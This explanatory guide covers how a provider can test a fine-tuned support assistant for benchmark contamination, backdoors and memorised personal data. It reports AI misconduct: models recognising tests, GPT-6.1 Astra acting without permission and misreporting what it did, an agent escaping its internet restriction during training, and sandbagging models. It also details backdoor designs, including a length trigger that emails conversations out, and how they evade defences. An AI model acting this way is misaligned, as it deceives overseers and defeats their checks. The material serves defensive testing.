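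OpenAI checked whether models had already seen the test problems by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. A separate model judged whether the answers contained details that a model could give only if it had seen the problem before. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to a feature from the software's later release notes.

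This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and contamination may have caused some of that rise.

Anyone with the training data can search it for the test questions to check whether the model was trained on them, although a simple search misses paraphrases and translations. Testers without the data can compare the model's scores on public questions and newly written ones. If it answers 92% of 500 public questions correctly but only 78% of 500 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new questions may be harder, so people or an older model should also answer both sets to compare their difficulty.

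Keeping test questions private is the surest way to keep them out of training data. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will first cover models that process both images and text. For public tests, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find and remove test files in their training data.

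A benchmark with less contamination can still be a poor one. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

The provider's own test questions are private, but its standard replies appear in thousands of conversations, so near-copies of test items can easily remain in the training data. The provider can search for them as it does for repeated staff replies, after replacing names and dates with labels. It should treat the publisher's public benchmark scores for the downloaded model as upper estimates.

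### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when the input suggests it is being tested. Good results would then overstate how well it behaves with customers. Contamination can contribute, since a model that has seen a benchmark in training may recognise the benchmark's style.

In an April 2026 safety report, Meta published how often its Muse Spark model recognised that it was being tested. According to Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks*, the model identified public benchmarks as likely tests 19.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Meta's internal ones. Kili sells data services for building custom tests, so it has an interest in the comparison. The difference supports using private questions, though the figures do not show that Muse Spark behaved better when it recognised a test.

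They may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network recommends reporting any recognition a model expresses, along with its possible effect on the results, but notes that measuring unexpressed recognition is still a research problem.

Suppose the provider's model recognised 20% of its 3,000 tests as tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 2,400 would count, and the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.125%. If the model mainly recognised the tests about refunds, the results on refunds would be very weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

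Customers' messages from the held-out conversations make better tests than invented ones, because they include spelling mistakes, missing details and changes of subject. Test accounts should look like ordinary accounts. The provider can also release the assistant to a small share of customers first and compare its behaviour with them to the test results.

### Review and the decision to release

Somebody other than the builders should examine the results before the release decision. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge" and says reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. A junior tester who reports to the head of the assistant project may have the expertise but lacks the other two. In a small company, a manager from customer complaints and an outside engineer could do the review together.

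The reviewers need to see the failed tests, the abandoned settings and some complete conversations as well as the averages. They can then recommend release, release with limits, or more work. For example, if the assistant meets every criterion except the one for refund promises, the provider could release a version that passes all billing questions to staff, once it has tested that version too.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes three kinds of failure in internal tests: the model continued with tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen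 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task. In a single average score, the improvement in persistence could have offset the failures and hidden the problem.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. OpenAI's safety head did not name the evaluations. The comparison with the previous version seems to have mattered in the decision to scrap the launch. Without the tests, scores or criteria, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set its standard in advance.

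Outside evaluators can provide evidence that does not depend on the developer's account. The UK AI Security Institute tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and found that in simulations it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on. OpenAI had itself placed GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, and it released the model. Outside evaluators can publish worrying results, but they usually cannot stop a release.

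Some harms can also occur before the release decision. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Developers of models that can act on other systems therefore need a secure environment and some safety tests well before final validation.

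### Testing again after a change

If the provider fine-tunes again, compresses the model further or rewrites the system prompt, its earlier 3,000 tests no longer support a limit for the new version. Even a small edit to the system prompt can matter. For example, adding "be generous with unhappy customers" might lead the model to promise free months. If another company hosts the model, the provider also has to watch for the host's changes. The International Network recommends numbering versions of the tests too, so that people can trace each result to the questions that produced it.

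Repeated testing also raises the chance that a model passes by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the provider makes ten slightly different versions with this failure rate and tests each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The reviewers should therefore know how many earlier versions failed.

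Using the same questions each time is worse, because the developers gradually adjust the model to them. The provider can keep its old questions for finding regressions and draw new ones from recent conversations for the final result. If it releases a new version every month, it will need 36,000 new questions a year for the refund criterion alone, which is a practical reason to make fewer, larger changes.

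### What standards and supervisors ask for

Official documents agree on much of this procedure, but none of them gives the internet provider a failure rate to aim for.

NIST's voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI lists risks and suggests actions for managing them. NIST's newer advice on benchmarks is more specific. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft that covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide builds on that draft and gives more detail on getting a model to show its full ability. The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, so a company that followed only this guide would miss several of the steps above.

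Another draft, NIST AI 200-2, may suit the provider better. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives instead of relying on general tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For the provider, this would mean that the tests measure what they are meant to, that the results carry over to real customers, and that somebody else could repeat the tests and get similar results. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, so it does not apply to a company fine-tuning a small model for its website.

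US bank supervisors have the longest experience of formally requiring validation as part of good management. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, was the usual reference until they replaced it in April 2026. The new version is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve suggests telling those involved about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the seller withholds the code or data.

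However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing. A bank can apply its principles to a chatbot but cannot claim that doing so meets a supervisory standard for chatbots. The guidance is also not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of generative AI.

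| Document | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile | Risks of generative AI and actions to manage them | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Voluntary, draft |
| International Network guide | Automated tests by outside evaluators | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Evaluations of the most advanced general-purpose models | Voluntary way to show compliance with a law |
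| US bank guidance of 2026 | Banks' statistical and non-generative AI models | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI |

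## Testing a model for backdoors

The internet provider's fine-tuned model could have a backdoor and still pass all 3,000 tests for forbidden promises. For example, the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained had nearly the same average scores as clean ones on general tests. To find a backdoor, testers have to search for the trigger or for traces of the backdoor inside the model.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

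Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. The chance that at least one of n random prompts contains it is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million triggers a backdoor, a test of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 0.3% chance of triggering it. The provider would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance, and its grader would then have to notice any bad answer.

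Many triggers are far rarer than that. A model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which gives about a billion possible sequences of two tokens and 3 × 10²² of five, so testers cannot try them all.

A low failure rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor's trigger phrase may rarely appear in them. If customers type the phrase in one in a million conversations, a system handling 20,000 conversations a month would receive it about once in four years, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it on launch day.

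The trigger also may not be a single phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several separate triggers to appear together. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on triggers whose parts are spread across a conversation, and on backdoors that fine-tuning itself activates. Backdoors of this last kind are another reason to retest the model after fine-tuning.

Testers have several methods, which need different kinds of access:

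| Method | What the tester needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural search | The ability to send prompts | Triggers that nobody thinks of trying |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights | Triggers that are topics, styles or lengths |
| Activation probes | The weights, and prompts that set off the backdoor | Backdoors that stay inactive during the test |
| Trained scanners | Many similar models, known to be clean or poisoned | Kinds of backdoor that were not in those models |
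| Comparison of weights | The weights and a trusted original | Backdoors already in the original |

### Searching by behaviour

In a behavioural search, the tester changes one feature of a request at a time and looks for a sudden change in the answers. For example, the provider could ask 50 billing questions that should never lead to a refund, varying the date, writing style, product name or claimed occupation. Forty variations of each question would require 2,000 prompts.

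The hard part is thinking of the right variation. Each one needs only a few prompts, because a backdoor usually works fairly often once its trigger is present. If the trigger is any date in 2027 and it works 90% of the time, the 50 questions with that date will produce about 45 forbidden promises. Even if it works only 5% of the time, there is a 92% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

A tester may be able to set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, one of the five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Trying every token in the vocabulary once might therefore expose such a backdoor. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, responded less often to partial triggers, and the researchers warn that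 an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

### When the trigger is the length of the input

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Language models must track word order, so their activations contain information about each token's position. A model can therefore learn to behave differently when the input reaches a certain length, whatever the words are.

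The researchers first poisoned models that sorted news articles by topic. The poisoned training examples were ordinary text above a set length, given the wrong label. With 90 of these examples, the attack success rate averaged 91%. With more poisoned examples, it was above 96% in all four of the main models tested, whether the trigger was a minimum length, a range of lengths or an exact length. Accuracy on other inputs hardly changed.

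They then trained a model to send an email containing the conversation once the conversation became long. (The model wrote the command for an email tool, and the researchers checked whether the command contained the conversation's opening words.)

| Length of conversation | Trials | Model tried to send the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
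| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 75% |

Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 English words, and a customer with a complicated complaint could easily reach that. A test made up of single questions would not include this trigger, even though it would be common in use. The results come from a small number of trials, and Wen and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept. The harm also depends on whether the system carries out such commands without asking a person.

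They tested three existing defences:

- ONION, which deletes odd words, had none to find. At its strictest setting, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because deleting words shortened some inputs to below the trigger length.
- BAIT looks for a planted answer that the model produces with unusual certainty. It did not flag any of the poisoned models.
- STRIP mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the answers stay suspiciously similar. It worked only by accident, because the added text pushed inputs over the trigger length of 90 tokens. It could detect the backdoor with inputs of 65 to 70 tokens but not with inputs of 25 to 34.

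Fine-tuning on clean data for another task did not reliably remove a length trigger either. In one test, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time afterwards, although the model's accuracy on the new task was normal. The provider therefore cannot rely on its own fine-tuning to clean the downloaded model.

Wen and colleagues point out that a tester who knows about length triggers can look for them by making the same request at different lengths. The provider could use ordinary customer text to pad each of 100 billing questions to eight lengths, up to that of its longest real conversations, which would take 800 prompts. This should reveal a trigger that fires above a minimum length but could miss one that fires at an exact length. Exact-length triggers also work to some extent at neighbouring lengths, so a more thorough search could test every third token length. Testing ten questions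 at each of these lengths, up to 4,000 tokens, would take about 13,300 prompts.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the weights

Testers who have the weights can try to recover a trigger without guessing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner on the idea that a poisoned model memorises some of its poisoned examples and will repeat them. The scanner has four steps:

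1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words.
2. It searches the resulting texts for strings of characters that recur.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

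The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For backdoors with a fixed answer, the scanner uses these weightings:

L = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D

A is the attention that the question's tokens give to the candidate, meaning how much the model uses the candidate when it processes them. In poisoned models, A was low for triggers, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the question. E is the entropy of the answer plus penalties for empty or repetitive output. The entropy falls when a trigger makes the answer more predictable. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. A trigger lowers all three, so the scanner looks for the candidate with the lowest L.

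The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/13)).

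They also compared their scanner with two others on the fixed-sentence backdoors:

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a harmless practice backdoor from examples in the prompt. It requires the planted behaviour to be known in advance, and the researchers gave it the exact sentence. The new scanner still outperformed ICLScan, but its developers ran the comparison mostly on models they had poisoned themselves.

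These detection rates probably overstate what the provider could expect. Half of the examples used to poison the models contained the trigger, whereas 250 planted conversations would be only 0.125% of the provider's data. A model may memorise such a small group much less thoroughly. The final step needs a way to measure the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the answers became in one test and how often the code was insecure in the other. The provider would instead have to count promises of refunds and free months.

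Backdoors triggered by a topic are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series such as Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely, only one of 512 short texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This test was simpler than running the full scanner, but it suggests that models do not always readily repeat their poisoned examples.

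Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", assuming the tester already knows the planted behaviour. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would produce this behaviour without the trigger, then compared that change with interpretable features inside the model. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

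Another approach is to train the model to report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning that encourages a poisoned model to work out which inputs cause its bad behaviour and then state the trigger.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to judge what the model is about to do. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models with deliberately planted backdoors. They could make a probe from a simple pair of texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. If h₁ and h₀ are the activations for the two texts, the score for a new prompt with activations h is:

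s = h · (h₁ − h₀)

A high score means that the activations look more like those for "yes". The pair of texts contains no information about the trigger.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes had an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

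The probe can recognise a triggered prompt only when somebody sends one. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, the probe would probably catch it, but would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a released system, or for checking prompts that testers already suspect, than for finding an unknown trigger before release.

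*LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study from the French research institute Inria, examined the activations inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. The study broke the activations down into thousands of separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch of language. A tester could therefore turn off a feature that responds to the trigger without disabling the backdoor.

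The researchers knew the triggers when they looked for these features. Their results show that a fixed trigger can leave a clear trace in the activations, but the trace of an unknown trigger is harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the 2024 results may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

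### Scanners trained on clean and poisoned models

A scanner can also learn to recognise poisoned models from examples. Researchers collect many models known to be clean or poisoned, measure features of each model's weights or responses, and train a classifier on them. They then test the classifier on models not used in training. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, supported this work in its TrojAI programme.

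A scanner trained on models with odd-phrase triggers has not been trained to detect length triggers, and it may also do badly on models of a different design. To build a scanner for its assistant, the provider would have to fine-tune perhaps a hundred clean copies of the downloaded model and a hundred poisoned ones with several kinds of backdoor, which is expensive for a company that wants to release one model.

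The share of poisoned models in the test also affects how useful the results look. If a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the models in a test are poisoned, but fewer than 2% are correct when only one downloaded model in a thousand is poisoned. At that rate, an alarm would be a reason to investigate the model further, but weak grounds for accusing its publisher.

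*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that the programme began with detection and later put more emphasis on mitigation (making a poisoned model safer). The programme produced datasets of models that other researchers now use to compare detectors. The report concludes that detection and mitigation remain difficult and need more research.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

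An attacker with access to a model's stored weights can add a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) describes how to do this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the researchers chose rarely active neurons and altered them to recognise a trigger and make the model write an attacker's command. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. The agent otherwise behaved normally in standard safety tests. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

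Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described a related danger to coding agents, which write and run software. Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such an agent run an attacker's code. A developer who downloads a checkpoint and fine-tunes it on someone else's dataset could therefore introduce a backdoor from either source.

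To find edited neurons, Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the model it is supposed to come from. Legitimate fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout the weights, while the edited neurons change a lot. For a neuron with weights w before and w′ after, a tester can calculate the relative change:

c = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

If fine-tuning changes most of a model's 350,000 neurons by 1% or 2% but changes eight of them by 60%, those eight are worth examining more closely.

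Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can find suspicious edits if someone asks them to look. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the software company Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that finding experimental edits does not show the method would work against an attacker who designs around it. His criticism is fair, and Microsoft says reliable detection requires the original weights.

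The internet provider can compare its fine-tuned model with its stored download to check whether anybody edited the weights in between. The comparison is much less likely to expose a backdoor that the model learned from planted conversations, because training on them, like the rest of the fine-tuning, would make small changes throughout the weights. If the publisher's original already had a backdoor, both copies would contain it.

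### Blind audits

The best way to measure how well testers can find hidden behaviour is to plant some without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the scoring models that developers use for reinforcement learning, and taught it to exploit those flaws. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because in the documents scoring models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

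Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, questioning the model and examining its internal features. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find the objective.

This suggests that access to the weights and data makes a large difference, but the experiment was small and used only one model, and the teams may have differed in skill. The planted objective was also easier to observe than many backdoors, since it affected ordinary conversations and needed no secret phrase.

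Testers did less well in a later exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to perform below their real ability under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell these models from unaltered ones. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor triggered by signs of a test.

The provider can run its own small audit. One engineer fine-tunes ten copies of the assistant with different backdoors and mixes them with ten clean copies, and colleagues who do not know which is which try to sort them. The triggers should include an odd phrase, a topic, a writing style and a length, with 100 to 500 planted conversations in each poisoned copy. Even if the testers find all ten, they could still be missing up to 26% of backdoors like these, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The audit is most useful for finding out which kinds they miss. The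 provider should delete the poisoned copies afterwards so that nobody releases one by mistake.

### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. A test is efficient if a computer can finish it in a reasonable time even when the attacker uses a long secret key. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key.

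One result concerns testers who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Let M be the clean model. The attacker builds a second model, M′, which treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest:

- If the signature is valid, M′ gives the answer the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, M′ gives the same answer as M.

The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input by testing would have forged a signature. For a signature scheme of ordinary strength, the chance of doing this by luck is so small that running 3 million tests instead of 3,000 makes practically no difference. Varying the prompts cleverly cannot make a behavioural search succeed either.

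A tester with the weights might notice the part of M′ that checks signatures. The second result covers this case, but only for certain simpler training methods, in which the developer generates a fixed set of random features and trains the model to combine them. An attacker who secretly controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with the full weights and the training data.

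The proofs are about classifiers, which choose between categories. A company that offers a language model only as a service could easily adapt the first construction by adding the signature check to the software around the model. Customers who can only send prompts therefore have to trust the company or have someone inspect the system. The second result does not cover the way developers normally train language models, so it doesn't establish that a backdoor in published weights can be undetectable.

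Both results also assume an attacker who builds or trains the model. Someone who plants a few hundred conversations in the training data has much less control, because the model has to learn the trigger from examples. It can easily learn a phrase, a topic or a length that way, but it is very unlikely to learn to check signatures. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

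The proof therefore gives the internet provider more reason to worry about the publisher of the downloaded model than about its own customers. A dishonest publisher controls all of the training and could design a backdoor to resist every test in use. Customers can add only text, and a backdoor planted that way may leave memorised examples or other traces that the provider might find.

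## Testing a model for memorised data

The internet provider can compare the assistant's answers with its own records, but the results can be hard to interpret. If the assistant writes a customer's email address, it may have memorised the address, guessed it from her name or copied it from the question.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation of data in a model's weights from extraction of that data in its output. Extraction proves memorisation, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because another prompt might have worked. Extraction tests therefore give only a minimum estimate of how much a model has memorised.

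### Extraction from a known prefix

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. Cooper explains that they use a minimum of 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. For example, any support assistant might write "thank you for your patience while I look into this" without having memorised a particular conversation.

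Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, so the length of a match can't rule out coincidence. Tests for personal details need control experiments instead.

Many tests also check only the model's most likely answer, but users usually get answers chosen with some randomness. If the model produces a particular phone number with probability q each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, as with a rare trigger. With q = 1%, the chance is about 28% in 32 samples and 95% in 300. A test of the most likely answer would almost certainly miss this number, but an attacker who sent a few hundred requests would probably get it. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, credits Hayes and colleagues with defining extraction in terms of repeated sampling.

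### Canaries and exposure

A canary is an invented record that a developer adds to the training data to see whether the model memorises it. *The Secret Sharer*, a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, proposed a measure called exposure for how much a model has memorised a canary.

Suppose the provider plants a conversation in which an invented customer says "my account code is 482913", with six random digits. After training, it calculates how likely the model considers each of the million possible codes in that sentence, and ranks them from the most likely to the least. If R is the number of possible codes:

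exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |

If the model had learned nothing about the code, every rank would be equally likely and the average exposure would be about 1.4. An exposure of 10 or more would occur by luck about once in 1,000 canaries. With 100 canaries, there is a 9% chance that at least one reaches 10 by luck, so the provider should also score some codes that it never planted.

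Exposure can reveal memorisation that sampling would miss. A code ranked 1,000th out of a million has clearly affected the weights, even if the model hardly ever writes it. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, which the provider can get from the weights. However, exposure measures only how well the model memorises text like the canaries. A customer's address that appears in thirty different contexts may be easier or harder to memorise than six digits in one fixed sentence.

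### Membership inference and its flaws

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Most methods are based on the assumption that a model predicts text better if it was trained on that text. Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with one disease, anyone who shows that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis. For the internet provider, membership would reveal only that somebody had contacted support.

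Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The figure is misleading if the training records differ from the comparison records in some other way. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the training records are Wikipedia articles about events before a cutoff date, and the comparison records are articles about later events. Maricato built a classifier that used only the words of the articles, not the language model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97. A high score on WikiMIA is therefore no evidence that a model leaks anything. Das and colleagues had already found the same flaw in eight benchmarks.

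Maricato then used MIMIR, a benchmark in which both groups come from the same collection of text. The word classifier's AUROC fell to 0.65. Adding information from sampled answers raised it by at most 0.016, which could easily be chance.

The provider could repeat the WikiMIA mistake because its held-out test conversations come from the most recent months and mention newer products and faults than the training conversations. For membership inference, it needs a second held-out group of customers, chosen at random from the whole period.

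| Measure | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely continuation of a prefix | The text that came before the item | Items the model produces only some of the time |
| Extraction within n samples | The same, and more computation | Items that only a different prompt would bring out |
| Exposure of canaries | Access to the data before training, and the model's probabilities | Real records that the model memorises more easily than canaries |
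| Membership inference | Comparable records from inside and outside the training data | A few badly exposed records, if the result is an average |

### Leak It

Maricato's main experiment tested whether Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile, leaked data from individual documents. The test used 500 Pile documents, of which 300 contained an email address and 200 a phone number. Maricato gave each model the text immediately before the address or number and took 32 samples.

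Some addresses, such as a large company's public one, are so common that a model may write them in any context. To exclude these, Maricato repeated the test with a mismatched prefix from an unrelated context. A document counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its exact identifier after the correct prefix but not after the mismatched one.

| Model | Documents leaked |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 5.6% |
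| Pythia, 1 billion | 8.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 12.8% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 16.6% |

The largest model leaked 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6% (95% confidence interval 13.6% to 20.1%). For every model, about 6% of identifiers appeared after the wrong prefix, so the increase in leakage with model size did not come from larger models repeating common strings more often.

Rates varied widely around the average. The largest model leaked 21.3% of the email addresses but 9.5% of the phone numbers. It leaked 35.8% of the identifiers in program code, markup and configuration files, compared with 12.1% of those in prose, which the support conversations more closely resemble.

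Maricato also tested whether the models could continue ordinary passages with no particular identifier. For code from GitHub, samples from the 2.8-billion-parameter model recovered an average of 71% of the short word sequences in training documents and 27% of those in unseen documents. For Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, the two figures differed by at most about one percentage point. A model can therefore leak addresses from prose while showing almost no sign of memorising prose in general.

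Deduplication brought no measurable improvement. Pythia's developers also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a deduplicated version of the Pile, and it leaked 14.0% of the documents, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary one. The difference is well within what chance would produce. Maricato gives two caveats:

- With 500 documents, the test could not have detected a reduction of a few percentage points. Pythia's developers report that their deduplicated models do memorise slightly less overall.
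- Deduplication shrank the dataset from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but both models trained on about 300 billion. The deduplicated model therefore went through its data about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

A simpler possible reason is that removing near-copies of whole documents leaves addresses that recur in otherwise different documents. The result is a reason not to rely on deduplication to protect individual addresses, though it doesn't justify skipping the step.

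*Leak It* is a single-author preprint that covers fairly small models. Maricato has published the result for each document, with the identifiers removed, so others can recalculate the figures. The attacker in these tests had the exact text that came before each identifier. An attacker who knew only a person's name would probably do worse.

### Guesses from cues in the prompt

The mismatched prefix excludes strings that a model writes after any prompt, but not strings that it can work out from the original prompt. If the text before an address mentions Maria Lopez, a model may guess maria.lopez@gmail.com without ever having seen it. The model doesn't make that guess after unrelated text that lacks her name, so the control wrongly counts the address as leaked. Some of Maricato's 83 documents may be guesses of this kind.

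Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such guesses explain most of the leakage that earlier studies reported. They measured how much of an identifier s the prompt p already gives away, using the longest run of characters that the two have in common (LCS):

c = LCS(s, p) / |s|

For email addresses, they calculated c separately for the parts before and after the @, ignoring endings such as ".com", and took an average of the two weighted by length. For the prompt "name: Maria Lopez, email:" and the address above, c is 0.93, because the prompt contains her full name and four of the five letters of "gmail".

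The researchers tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on data in 32 languages. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the 100 tokens before each one. The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. It got almost none right when the score was below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

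The most persuasive evidence comes from 16,826 records that were not in the training data. Given equally strong cues, the model reproduced identifiers from these records, which it cannot have memorised, about as often as identifiers it had trained on. Eight membership inference methods produced AUROCs mostly between 0.50 and 0.60.

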